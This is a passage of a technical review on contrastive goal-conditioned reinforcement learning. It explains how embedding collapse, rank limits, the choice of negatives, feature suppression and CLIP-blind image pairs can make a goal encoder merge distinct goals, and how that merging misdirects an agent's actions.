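where $v$ is the corresponding input direction. In a single layer, the growth rate relative to current size depends only on $X$. Here it also depends on the square of the other layer's singular value, so directions that are already strong grow disproportionately fast.

For example, suppose the data support two directions equally, with $v^{\top}Xv=1$ for each, and both layers have equal singular values. The network's total gain along a direction, $p=\sigma_1\sigma_2$, then satisfies $dp/dt=2p^2$, with solution $p(t)=p(0)/(1-2p(0)t)$. If the gains start at 0.10 and 0.05, after time 4 they are 0.50 and 0.083. Their ratio has risen from 2 to 6 purely because of the starting weights, whereas a single layer would have kept it at 2.

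Under the formula, the larger gain becomes infinite at time 5, which cannot happen in practice because $X$ changes during training. Once the strong directions separate positives from negatives, the $\alpha_{ij}$ for the negatives shrink. Both sums in $X$ then shrink too, so the weak directions grow little from then on. They remain small but nonzero, so two goals that differ only along one of them have distinct but very close vectors.

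In Jing and colleagues' simulations, adding layers collapsed more dimensions, and the result was similar with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) between the layers. Their theory explains why depth favours a few directions, but it doesn't predict how many of them a convolutional goal encoder will keep.

### Whether contrastive training holds rank steady

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that embeddings can lose dimensions during contrastive training, but the number lost differs between experiments. In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) trained SimCLR with 128-dimensional embeddings of length 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. The singular values fell steeply. They also trained a version in which each image has a probability distribution over embeddings, with a penalty that pushes these distributions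 towards covering the whole sphere. In this version the singular values fell less steeply, and the number of dominant components on CIFAR-100 nearly doubled.

A flatter spectrum did not always come with better classification. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 54.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.4% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10. The new version did slightly worse than SimCLR on Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, though Jeong and colleagues show spectra only for the CIFAR sets.

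Giakoumoglou and colleagues report much less collapse. They trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 with 256-dimensional embeddings and measured effective rank, a count of the dimensions in use that "Measuring how many dimensions the goal embeddings use" defines. These are their averages over five seeds:

| Training objective | Effective rank (of 256) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
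| Contrastive loss alone | 166.0 | 41.8% |
| Contrastive loss and a regulariser | 89.3 | 49.5% |
| Contrastive and prediction losses | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive and prediction losses and the regulariser | 87.5 | 55.0% |

The prediction loss trains the encoder to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. The regulariser pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, so they should in principle span the whole embedding space.

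In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiments, the regulariser roughly halves the effective rank, which is evidence against their conclusion that the contrastive loss cannot keep the rank as high as a regulariser can. The regulariser does improve accuracy, so it evidently helps in some way other than adding dimensions.

They also argue that small batches make collapse worse, because fewer negatives provide less repulsion. Reducing the batch from 512 to 128 images cut accuracy from 51.6% to 44.2% without the regulariser, and from 55.0% to 52.8% with it. These results fit the argument, but they do not report the effective rank at each batch size, so the drop could have another cause.

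The contrastive encoders in these studies used about two thirds of their dimensions in one setup and far fewer in others, so the results give no default value for rank. All three groups also worked with distorted images rather than future states, so anyone training a goal encoder has to measure its rank directly.

### The limit set by embedding size

Even an encoder that avoids collapse has only as many dimensions as its designer gave it. Let the rows of Φ be the vectors φ(s,a) for all state-action pairs, and let the rows of Ψ be the vectors ψ(g) for all goals. An inner-product critic's table of scores is then $\Phi\Psi^{\top}$, whose rank is at most the embedding size $d$. Collapse tightens this limit, because if the goal vectors vary along only $r$ directions, the score differences between goals have rank at most $r$.

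How much harm the loss of dimensions does depends on what the scores have to represent. The contrastive critic learns the logarithm of the ratio $p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$, and the softmax exponentiates it, turning modest differences in score into large differences in probability. This is why the circle at the start of this section can separate 256 goals in two dimensions.

The limit is stricter for a related method that fits the ratio itself. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the *forward-backward* representation, which consists of a vector $F(s,a,z)$ for the current state and action, where the vector $z$ selects a policy, and a vector $B(s',a')$ for a future state and action. Training makes $F\cdot B$ approximate the discounted frequency with which that policy will visit the future state-action pair, divided by the pair's frequency in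 the data. To command a goal, the user sets $z=B(g)$, so $B$ serves as a goal encoder.

Touati and Ollivier expected a low-rank approximation of the table of discounted visits to keep long-range structure and blur local detail. For a policy with transition matrix $P$, this table is $\sum_t\gamma^tP^t$. An eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue μ is also an eigenvector of the table, with eigenvalue $1/(1-\gamma\mu)$. Patterns that vary smoothly across space have μ close to 1, so they dominate the table and the best low-rank approximation favours them.

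In one example, an agent on a ring of 64 cells stays put half the time and otherwise steps left or right at random. With γ = 0.99, the table of visits has eigenvalue 81 for a wave with one cycle around the ring, 6.5 for a wave with eight cycles, and 1 for the pattern that alternates from one cell to the next. The best 17-dimensional approximation keeps the constant pattern and the waves of up to eight cycles, which take two dimensions each. It loses any detail finer than about four cells, including most of what distinguishes a goal from the cell next to it.

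This blur appeared in a simulated maze of four rooms, where the agent's value map was visibly smoother with 25 dimensions than with 75. With 25, the agent performed worse and often stopped right next to its goal, which counted as a failure because the agent earned a reward only for reaching the exact goal cell. Performance also rose with the number of dimensions on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where coming close enough counted as success. On these tasks, the largest version matched a conventional goal-conditioned agent.

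Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation of a finite environment needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the matrix of discounted visits always has full rank. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, so scaling up such a reward increases the error by the same factor.

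That is a worst case over all possible rewards. Reaching a goal requires much less, because the agent only has to rank its actions correctly. Touati and Ollivier argue that $2n$ dimensions are enough to navigate an $n$-dimensional grid, so four are enough for a two-dimensional grid of any size.

*Shift Before You Learn* (2025) separates near misses from larger errors by counting both how often an agent reaches the exact goal and how often it gets within two steps of it. The experiments reduce the true table of visits to various ranks and let the agent act greedily on the result. Accuracy improved when the table left out the first few steps after the current state, especially at low rank. This may be because leaving out those steps removes fine detail that a low-rank approximation would otherwise lose. On the ring, leaving out one step multiplies each pattern's eigenvalue by its μ, which is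 0.998 for the longest wave and 0 for the alternating pattern.

Sakib and colleagues found that corrupting exact distance representations had little effect on navigation, but this does not show that losing dimensions hardly matters. Under one severe corruption, the representation lost nearly all information about the order of distant goals, yet success fell by only 6.4 percentage points for a value-based learner and 5.1 points for contrastive reinforcement learning. All sixteen corrupted settings stayed within 7.6 points of the original, with confidence intervals that included zero. The strongest corruption, however, reversed the order of distant goals and left nearby goals almost perfectly ordered, whereas low-rank blurring preserves the long-range layout and confuses neighbours.

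Blurring is a plausible but unproven risk for contrastive goal encoders. The experiments on it all used tables or critics that represent the ratio itself, and taking the logarithm changes which errors are penalized most. Blurring is most likely to cause harmful aliasing when the user needs precision, for example when a 2 cm error would keep a peg out of its hole.

### Embedding size and initial weights in practice

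The most direct test of whether larger embeddings help contrastive critics is in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023), which trained a simulated robot arm from a fixed dataset of camera images, using separate encoders φ and ψ. Embeddings with 16 dimensions gave considerably higher success rates than embeddings with 128 or 512. Eysenbach and colleagues had already found in 2022 that smaller embeddings worked better on fixed datasets. These results suggest that too few dimensions are not the main problem for contrastive critics.

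Zheng and colleagues suggest that larger embeddings carry more noise and that small ones limit overfitting. Another of their comparisons, on a drawer-opening task, supports this. A three-layer image network succeeded 81% of the time, while the much larger ResNet-18 succeeded only 28% of the time. With ResNet-18, the policy's error on held-out data began to rise after 50,000 training steps, though its training error stayed low.

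They did not measure the rank of the embeddings, so the 512-dimensional encoder may have used no more directions than the 16-dimensional one. Still, the result shows that 16 dimensions were enough for those tasks, and that adding more can hurt for reasons unrelated to collapse. This result conflicts less with Touati and Ollivier's results than it seems to. Their agents collected their own data as they learned, which makes overfitting less likely, and their critic had to fit the ratio directly, which requires more dimensions.

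The starting weights also matter, as the two-layer theory would suggest. Zheng and colleagues drew the last-layer weights of φ and ψ uniformly from a very narrow range around zero, so that all embeddings start close together. On the drawer task, a range of ±10⁻¹² gave 82% success, compared with 33% for the more standard ±10⁻⁴. In a separate ablation, narrowing the range further, from ±10⁻¹² to ±10⁻¹⁶, reduced success from 83.2% to 71.3%.

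Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that an initialisation range of 10⁻¹⁶ could force all representations to collapse. The linear model offers some support, because growth in that model is proportional to current size, so reaching a given size takes roughly a third longer from 10⁻¹⁶ than from 10⁻¹². However, the model assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Zheng and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step and weakens this effect.

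The evidence for collapse is also indirect. Zheng and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of positive pairs were before training, but not how many directions the trained embeddings used. Multiplying every last-layer weight by the same small factor shortens the vectors without changing how many directions they span, so a narrow range of initial weights does not by itself remove dimensions. With three training runs of ten test episodes each, a 12-point difference could easily be chance.

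## How the choice of negatives leaves goals unseparated

An encoder with more than enough dimensions can still merge two goals that the user needs to keep apart. The contrastive loss compares each positive only with the negatives in its batch, so ψ learns whatever features help reject those negatives. It may miss a distinction because the confusable goal is rarely among the negatives, or because the negatives also differ from the positive in some more obvious way.

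### Rare comparisons

Suppose 1 in 1,000 goals in the data is confusable with a given positive. For the robot arm, this could be a photograph of the same table with the block on the other side. The probability that a set of 255 negatives contains no confusable goal is $0.999^{255}\approx 0.77$. So in about 77% of cases, the model can pick out the positive without any information about the block.

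To see what merging costs, suppose that ψ gives the confusable goals the same vector as the positive, and that the critic rejects all other negatives perfectly. If the batch contains $M$ confusable negatives, the model has to guess among $1+M$ equal candidates, and the loss is $\log(1+M)$. The average over random batches is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log(1+M)]\approx 0.198\log 2+0.025\log 3+0.002\log 4\approx 0.17$$

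where 0.198, 0.025 and 0.002 are the probabilities of one, two and three confusable negatives. Pure guessing costs 5.55 nats, so an encoder that ignores the block can still remove 97% of the loss. Larger batches make the omission more expensive:

| Negatives per positive | Chance of no confusable negative | Cost of merging (nats) | Loss from guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 77% | 0.17 | 5.55 |
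| 511 | 60% | 0.32 | 6.24 |
| 2,047 | 13% | 0.99 | 7.62 |
| 4,095 | 2% | 1.54 | 8.32 |

(The calculation assumes that no negative is an exact copy of the positive, and that the state and action fully determine which of the confusable goals follows. If they determine it only partly, the cost is lower.)

A particular pair of goals can be even harder to learn to separate. If each goal makes up 1 in 1,000 examples and nothing else in the data resembles either one, both appear in about 5% of batches of 256 and 76% of batches of 2,048.

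### The log K limit

A common way to judge a contrastive model is to use its loss to estimate *mutual information*, here how much the state and action reveal about the future state. With $K$ candidates, the estimate is $\log K$ minus the loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. This ceiling is the "log-K curse" in the subtitle of *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021). In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues also show that the estimate stays below the true value for every finite $K$, even when $\log K$ exceeds that value.

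The ceiling makes merged goals hard to detect. With 1,024 equally common goals, each fully determined by the state and action, the true information is log 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats. If there are 256 candidates, a critic that separates all the goals has a loss of 0.16, because a negative sometimes duplicates the positive, and its estimate is 5.38 nats. A critic that merges the goals in pairs discards log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about the goal, but its loss is only 0.15 higher, at 0.31, and its estimate is 5.23 nats.

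Using 256 candidates limits what the loss can measure, but an encoder can still learn to separate more than 256 goals. Ryu and colleagues prove that, with any number of candidates from two up, the loss reaches its optimum only if the exponentiated critic is proportional to the true ratio. Over many batches, every pair of the 1,024 goals eventually appears together, so an encoder that merges some of them still has a slightly higher loss.

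A better estimate of mutual information does not necessarily mean a better encoder. Ryu and colleagues add an answer to the multiple-choice question for when none of the candidates is the positive. This removes the critic's arbitrary offset and gave the most accurate estimates in their comparison, but it did not improve the downstream performance of image encoders. An agent might benefit more, because the offset can change how it ranks actions, but they did not test agents.

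### More weight on misclassified negatives

Rare comparisons would matter even less if every negative had the same influence on training. In fact, the ones that the critic gets wrong count for more. Zheng and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, write out the gradient of the binary objective on a negative goal's embedding:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\psi(g^-)}\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)=-\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^-)\big)\,\phi(s,a)$$

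The gradient pushes the negative's embedding away from φ(s,a), with a weight equal to the critic's probability that the negative is a positive. A negative that scores 4 has a weight of 0.98, and one that scores −4 has a weight of 0.02.

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) derive a similar weighting for InfoNCE with embeddings of length 1. Each negative's weight is its share of the softmax divided by the temperature. At the start of training, each of 256 candidates has a share of about 1/256. Later, if the critic gives almost no share to any negative except one with the same vector as the positive, that negative's share is about one half, which is 128 times as large.

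Even with this weighting on the embeddings, the network's weights may change slowly. Consider a linear goal encoder, ψ(x) = Wx, that gives the positive image $x_A$ and the confusable image $x_B$ the same vector. The loss pulls the positive's embedding toward $\phi(s,a)$ and pushes the negative's away, each with weight one half, so the update to $W$ is proportional to $\phi(s,a)(x_A-x_B)^{\top}$. Pixels that are the same in both images cancel. If the block covers 6 by 6 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, moving it changes 72 of the 4,096 pixels, and only those 72 contribute to the update.

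Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this automatic emphasis on hard negatives needs a large batch to work. They varied the batch size from 512 to 4,096 on simulated robot tasks, and performance rose with batch size until it levelled off, possibly because network capacity or the number of training steps had become the limit. They chose 2,048. They also suggest that the emphasis on hard negatives explains why their method succeeded 60% of the time on two real-robot tasks where the baselines made no progress. That comparison used only ten trials per task, and the methods also differed in several other design choices, so it cannot isolate the effect of that emphasis.

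On a simulated drawer task, increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 1 million transitions raised the agent's success rate from 31% to 84%. The critic's accuracy at telling real future states from random ones also rose, from 84% to 98%. An agent that relied on a separately pretrained image encoder stopped improving at about 250,000 transitions, which suggests that better embeddings account for much of the gain. However, a larger dataset adds positives as well as negatives, and gives the policy more actions to imitate.

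An accuracy of 98% is also weak evidence that the critic can separate a particular pair of goals. In the example with 1 confusable goal in 1,000, a critic could misclassify every confusable negative and still classify 99.9% of the negatives correctly.

### Feature suppression

Larger batches solve the problem only if the encoder needs the missing distinction to reject the added negatives. Often it can reject almost all of them using a simpler feature. *Feature suppression* occurs when a model relies on one predictive feature and neglects others. In Robinson and colleagues' formal definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution for every value of that feature, and distinguishes the feature if different values always map to separate regions of the embedding space.

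The InfoNCE loss can provably be the same for an encoder that arranges images by colour alone and one that arranges them by shape alone. With unit-length embeddings and infinitely many negatives, the loss has one term that falls as the two members of each positive pair move together and another that falls as the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. If each feature of the input is independent of the others and varied enough to fill the whole sphere by itself, both encoders can reach the lowest possible loss.

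Goal-conditioned critics often do not fix the length of their embeddings. Such a critic can reach its lowest possible loss only if it encodes every feature that is informative about the action. Training can still stall well before that point, once learning the easy features has removed most of the loss and learning the rest would reduce it by only, say, 0.17 nats.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether encoders with a lower loss learn better features. They trained 33 image encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each, and measured how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the embeddings. Encoders with a lower loss gave fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. They also trained 7 encoders on a second dataset, where a handwritten digit covered part of a photograph. Those with a lower loss were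 better at recognising the digit and worse at recognising the object in the photograph. These are correlations across a small number of encoders, but they contradict the assumption that further optimisation will eventually make an encoder learn the feature it has neglected.

When Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature or sampled harder negatives directly, the encoder learned different features. Shape and texture became easier to recover, but colour became harder to recover. Lowering the temperature gives harder negatives more weight. A negative with similarity 0.9 has 2.2 times the weight of one with similarity 0.5 when the temperature is 0.5, and about 300 times the weight when it is 0.07.

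Their second theorem explains this trade-off. If all positives and negatives in a comparison share a feature, that feature cannot help pick out the positive, and every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses it. Images that an encoder has trouble telling apart tend to share the features it already uses, so focusing training heavily on such images weakens how it represents those features. In a goal encoder, negatives chosen to teach the block's position could weaken the encoder's representation of, for example, whether the gripper is open.

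### Mazes that identify the positive

In contrastive training on trajectories, a *context feature* is anything that stays constant within a trajectory but differs between trajectories. When all the negatives come from other trajectories, this easy feature is enough to identify the positive almost perfectly. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, using the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze whose walls differ between levels.

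Ziarko and colleagues trained an encoder on 100,000 recorded solutions to mazes of 12 by 12 squares with four boxes. One network embedded both the current state and the future state, and the score depended on the distance between the two vectors. The encoder learned almost immediately to identify positives with nearly 100% accuracy. But when they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the states from each maze formed a tight, isolated cluster. A rank correlation along test trajectories confirmed that the distance between two embeddings was a poor guide to the number of moves between the states.

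The encoder had learned to recognise the walls, but it placed different arrangements of boxes in the same maze close together, much as encoder B encoded the table but not the block. Those arrangements are the goals a Sokoban player has to choose between, since the maze is fixed.

The batches contained 512 pairs, so the log K limit caps the information the loss can measure at log 512 ≈ 6.24 nats. If each of the 100,000 trajectories had its own maze, the maze alone would carry log 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats, and a model that recognised only the maze's walls would have a loss close to zero.

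Ziarko and colleagues formalise the problem by splitting each state into a context $c$, which is the same throughout the trajectory, and a temporal part, which changes. In Sokoban, the context is the walls and target squares, and the temporal part is the positions of the player and the boxes. Let $X$ be the current state, $X_+$ the future state and $C$ the context. The chain rule for mutual information gives

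$$I(X;X_+\mid C)=I(X;X_+)+I(X_+;C\mid X)-I(X_+;C)$$

The current state already shows the walls, so the context adds nothing to it as a predictor of the future state, and the middle term is zero. What remains is

$$I(X;X_+\mid C)=I(X;X_+)-I(X_+;C)$$

Ordinary contrastive training is designed to increase $I(X;X_+)$, which includes everything the two states share because they come from the same maze. The conditional quantity on the left subtracts that part. To train on it, Ziarko and colleagues propose drawing the negatives from the same context as the positive. All candidates then have the same walls, so the model has to distinguish them by the boxes and the player. The resulting objective is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information.

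They describe the resulting representation as ignoring context, which is slightly too strong. The best critic for the conditional objective is $\log[p(x_+\mid x,c)/p(x_+\mid c)]$ plus an offset, and it still depends on $c$ because a wall between two squares changes how many moves separate them. The conditional objective no longer rewards an encoder for using the walls to identify the context, but it can still reward one for using them to judge distance.

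### Negatives from the same trajectory

Most datasets have no context labels, so Ziarko and colleagues use the trajectory as a stand-in for context. Their method, CRTR, samples several positive pairs instead of one from each trajectory in the batch. Each future state is still a negative for all the other pairs, which now include pairs from its own trajectory. A *repetition factor* sets how many times each trajectory appears in the batch.

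A factor of 2 works well in all the settings tested, although it gives each state only one negative from its own trajectory in a batch of 512. The gradient weighting explains why one can be enough. A model that recognises only the maze can reject the other 510 negatives, but it has to guess between the positive and the negative from the same trajectory. That negative raises its loss from almost zero to log 2 ≈ 0.69, and nearly all the gradient comes from comparing these two states, which the model can't tell apart by their walls.

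Ziarko and colleagues tested CRTR on Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube, a sliding-tile puzzle, the light-switching puzzle Lights Out, and Digit Jumper, a grid game in which the number on each square sets the length of the next jump. They used the learned distances to guide a search through possible moves. They report that CRTR outperformed existing methods on four of the five puzzles, but describe it as strictly the best on only two and among the best on the rest. The gains over ordinary contrastive training were largest on Sokoban and Digit Jumper, where the board layout is a constant context.

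The Rubik's Cube has no constant context, since any arrangement can lead to any other. The improvement there was smaller, with 63% of cubes solved at one search budget, compared with 54% for ordinary contrastive training. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that parts of the cube change slowly enough to act as a temporary context. In the more scrambled part of a trajectory, just counting matching stickers classifies pairs with 90% accuracy.

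They also removed the search and had the agent always move to the neighbouring state closest to the goal in embedding space. Within 6,000 moves, CRTR solved nearly every instance of four puzzles. On the Rubik's Cube, its solutions averaged 449 moves, compared with 1,830 for ordinary contrastive training, though 26 are enough for any cube. Its success rate on Sokoban was low without search, probably because Sokoban has dead ends. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and an agent that looks only one move ahead can make such a push because it seems to bring the goal closer. Separating the goals within a maze evidently did not teach the encoder which moves are irreversible.

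Some evidence comes from outside puzzles. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, CRTR's distances had a rank correlation above 0.9 with time to the end of the trajectory, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for ordinary training. Ziarko and colleagues call this a little surprising and guess that the hand's starting position acts as a slowly changing context. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) applies the same sampling to agents that explore without rewards and reports a further gain in two environments, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze and a robot arm that picks objects from a bin.

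Using only negatives from the same trajectory reduced performance, as Robinson and colleagues' second theorem would suggest. Raising the repetition factor hurt performance only a little on Sokoban but considerably in many other environments. Adding a symmetric loss to the method, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues recommend for ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, worsened results on the Rubik's Cube.

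Adding one extra state from the same trajectory as a negative failed too. In an ordinary batch, every negative is also the positive of some other pair, which pulls its embedding back. The extra negative isn't a positive in any pair, so training only pushes its embedding away, and Ziarko and colleagues think the embedding drifts off as a result. Rescaling these negatives fixed the problem for cubes scrambled with 10 moves. With 15 or 20 moves, CRTR was still better, and on Sokoban it was the only variant that worked.

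Drawing negatives from the same trajectory can also make a critic that takes actions as input rank those actions unreliably. These experiments could not reveal this problem, because Ziarko and colleagues' critic compares only states and the moves of each puzzle are known in advance. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, write the optimal score as the logarithm of $p^{+}(g\mid s,a)/p^{-}(g)$ plus an offset, where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the distributions of positives and negatives. The score ranks actions reliably only if $p^{-}$ is the same for every action, and negatives from the same trajectory break this condition because they depend on what the agent did.

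In the earlier arm example, the block-on-the-left state has occupancy 0.30 after a left push and 0.03 after a right push. Suppose all negatives come from the same trajectory as the positive, and this state fills 25% of a typical trajectory with a left push and 2% of one with a right push. The scores are then roughly log(0.30/0.25) ≈ 0.18 and log(0.03/0.02) ≈ 0.41, so the right push ranks higher for the left-hand goal. A small share of these same-trajectory negatives does much less damage when other trajectories often reach the same goals. They are a greater concern when each trajectory has its own context, because then almost every negative from that context comes from the trajectory itself.

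### Photographs that CLIP embeds alike

Designers sometimes use an existing encoder for goals instead of training one. A popular choice is CLIP, a pair of networks that embed images and text in the same space. CLIP learns contrastively from photographs and their captions, with the other captions in the batch as negatives. Captions usually name the objects in a picture and seldom mention details such as which way a dog is facing, so CLIP can easily reject most negatives without encoding those details.

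Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP embeds alike. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. From these *CLIP-blind pairs* they built a test of 150 pairs with 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models that combine vision and language earned credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. Most models of that time scored below 25%, while GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it but far below people.

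Tong and colleagues then asked whether larger CLIP-style encoders had the same weakness. They sorted the differences into nine visual patterns and tested ten encoders on 15 pairs of images and descriptions for each pattern. Scale helped with only two patterns, colour and the state or condition of an object. These are some of the results, as percentages of pairs matched correctly:

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Orientation | Position and relations | Colour | Average over nine patterns |
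|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14 | 428 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 877 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 37.8 |
| DFN ViT-H-14 | 986 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ | 5,045 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Many robot goals specify orientation and position. With 15 pairs per pattern, each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Tong and colleagues also selected the original pairs because CLIP embeds them alike. The test therefore shows that such pairs exist and that larger encoders share the weakness, but not how common the pairs are among ordinary photographs.

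Later tests reuse the idea with new images. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) selects image pairs that have CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99 but look clearly different to people, and builds yes-or-no questions around the differences. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models actually look at an image again when their output claims they do. Its image pairs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 but differ in a detail that people can reliably see and that changes the correct answer.

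The cause may partly be how the score is computed from the embeddings. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the cosine similarity of two unit vectors cannot, for geometric reasons, represent spatial relations, negation, and which attribute belongs to which object. If that is right, harder negatives alone cannot fix these failures in CLIP. The paper instead compares each word with each image patch and feeds the resulting similarity map to a small network.

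A high similarity also doesn't prove that the embedding has lost the detail. Two length-1 vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, which may be enough for another network to separate them. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) finds that a language model can extract information from CLIP's image features that plain similarity scores miss. Low similarity can also mislead. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes, and describes this as normal for a general-purpose encoder.

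A policy network that receives a frozen CLIP embedding of the goal could learn to amplify a small difference between left and right, but a reward based on the distance between CLIP embeddings could not.

### Negatives that are really the same goal

Collecting more and harder negatives increases the opposite risk, that some of them are *false negatives*, goals the encoder should merge. The loss pushes their embeddings away from a state and action that would lead to them, or to something just as good.

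The problem is most obvious with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues train their contrastive critic on robot demonstrations in which all steps towards the same task share one instruction as their goal. If a batch of 256 steps covers 20 tasks equally, about 12 other steps share any given step's instruction. Treating their goals as negatives would penalise the critic for about 12 correct matches. They therefore count all matching steps as positives and weight them by their distance in time from the end of the task, which imitates the geometric sampling that image goals allow.

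Exact duplicates drawn at random do less harm with goal images. They have the same vector as the positive whatever the encoder does, and the frequency $p(g)$ in the optimal critic already accounts for them. Near-duplicates are worse because the encoder can separate them. For example, one of the two photographs of the block on the left was taken in the morning and the other at dusk. Lighting is a context feature, so a state recorded in the morning has a morning photograph as its positive, and the encoder can identify the dusk photograph as a negative by its lighting. The loss then rewards ψ for encoding the time of day, although the user wants the two goals merged.

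Negatives from the same trajectory remove this reward, since they all have the same lighting, but they introduce false negatives of their own. If the block reaches its target at step 60 of 100 and stays there, 40% of the states in that trajectory show the finished task. One of these can be the positive while another is the negative, and the encoder can then separate them only by incidental differences, such as the arm moving back to its parking position.

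Information about outcomes can prevent this. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) treats two simulated futures as a positive pair if they have the same or similar outcomes, and as a negative pair if they start from the same or similar situations but end differently. Its hard negatives include *perceptual-alias negatives*, which look alike but have different hidden outcomes. Under this rule, a photograph of the block on the other side of the same table would be a suitable hard negative, but the dusk photograph would not. The method needs an outcome label for each future, which a simulator can supply from its internal state. For real robots, the paper suggests approximating the label with object trackers, touch sensors or occasional manual labels, but errors in these approximate labels can again create false negatives.

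## When an aliased goal sends the agent to the wrong target

Two goals with nearly the same vector cause errors only when they require different behavior. Merging the morning and dusk photographs has no effect on the arm, because the same behavior achieves both goals. If left and right are merged, the arm may push the block one way and then the other, or leave it in the middle, and fail at both goals. Or it may reliably push the block left under both commands. This reliable error is harder to notice, because the arm looks competent and passes every test where the goal is on the left.

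### Nearly identical embeddings

Suppose the embeddings of goals A and B are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and no state-action vector φ(s,a) is longer than $M$. The earlier bound for an inner-product critic then implies that the two goals' scores for any action differ by at most $M\varepsilon$.

Suppose the best action for A outscores the next-best action by Δ. Changing the command to B can lower the best action's score by at most $M\varepsilon$ and raise another action's by at most $M\varepsilon$, so the original best action's lead is still at least $\Delta-2M\varepsilon$. If Δ is larger than $2M\varepsilon$, a greedy agent, which always takes the highest-scoring action, acts the same under both commands in that state. If Δ is smaller, its actions may or may not differ.

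The softmax temperature $T$ in the contrastive loss affects $M$. When the embeddings have length 1 and the loss divides scores by $T$, φ/T replaces φ, so $M=1/T$. In the earlier arm example, the left push scored 1.10 for the left-hand goal and the right push scored −1.20, a lead of 2.30. At $T=0.5$, any goal less than 0.57 from the left-hand goal must have the same best action, including a goal with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it (0.32 away). At $T=0.07$, the guarantee covers only goals less than 0.08 away, or a cosine similarity above about 0.997. A similarity of 0.95 can therefore be harmful at $T=0.07$ even though it is harmless at $T=0.5$.

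Eysenbach and colleagues do not fix the length of their embeddings, because normalising them or learning a temperature hurt performance. In such a critic, multiplying every φ by 10 and dividing every ψ by 10 leaves all scores unchanged but makes ε ten times smaller, so a distance between goal embeddings means little without also measuring φ. The bound is also conservative, because only the difference between two actions' vectors affects their ranking. The largest distance between φ(s,a) and φ(s,a′) in a given state can therefore replace $2M$.

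A policy may have its own temperature, τ. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy that, for discrete actions, chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{f/\tau}$. Lowering τ enlarges the lead and the $M\varepsilon$ term by the same factor, so the same action still ranks first but is chosen more often. If the wrong action leads by 0.5, the odds in its favour are about 1.6 to 1 at τ = 1 and about 148 to 1 at τ = 0.1.

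### Fully merged goals

The bound shows when two commands produce the same action, but not which goal that action leads to. When ψ(A) = ψ(B), the critic has a single score $f$ for both goals, and the expected binary objective adds their terms:

$$[p(A\mid s,a)+p(B\mid s,a)]\log\sigma(f)+[p(A)+p(B)]\log(1-\sigma(f))$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best merged critic:

$$f^{*}(s,a)=\log\frac{p(A\mid s,a)+p(B\mid s,a)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

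(InfoNCE leads to the same expression plus its usual arbitrary offset.)

Let A be the block on the left and B the block on the right, with these invented occupancies:

| | After going left | After going right | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Goal B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Ratio for B with separate embeddings | 0 | 5 | |
| Ratio for either goal when merged | 1.5 | 0.5 | |

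When A and B have separate embeddings, going right is clearly the best action for reaching B. Merging the embeddings gives going left the higher ratio, 1.5 against 0.5, so an agent told to reach B goes left and arrives at A.

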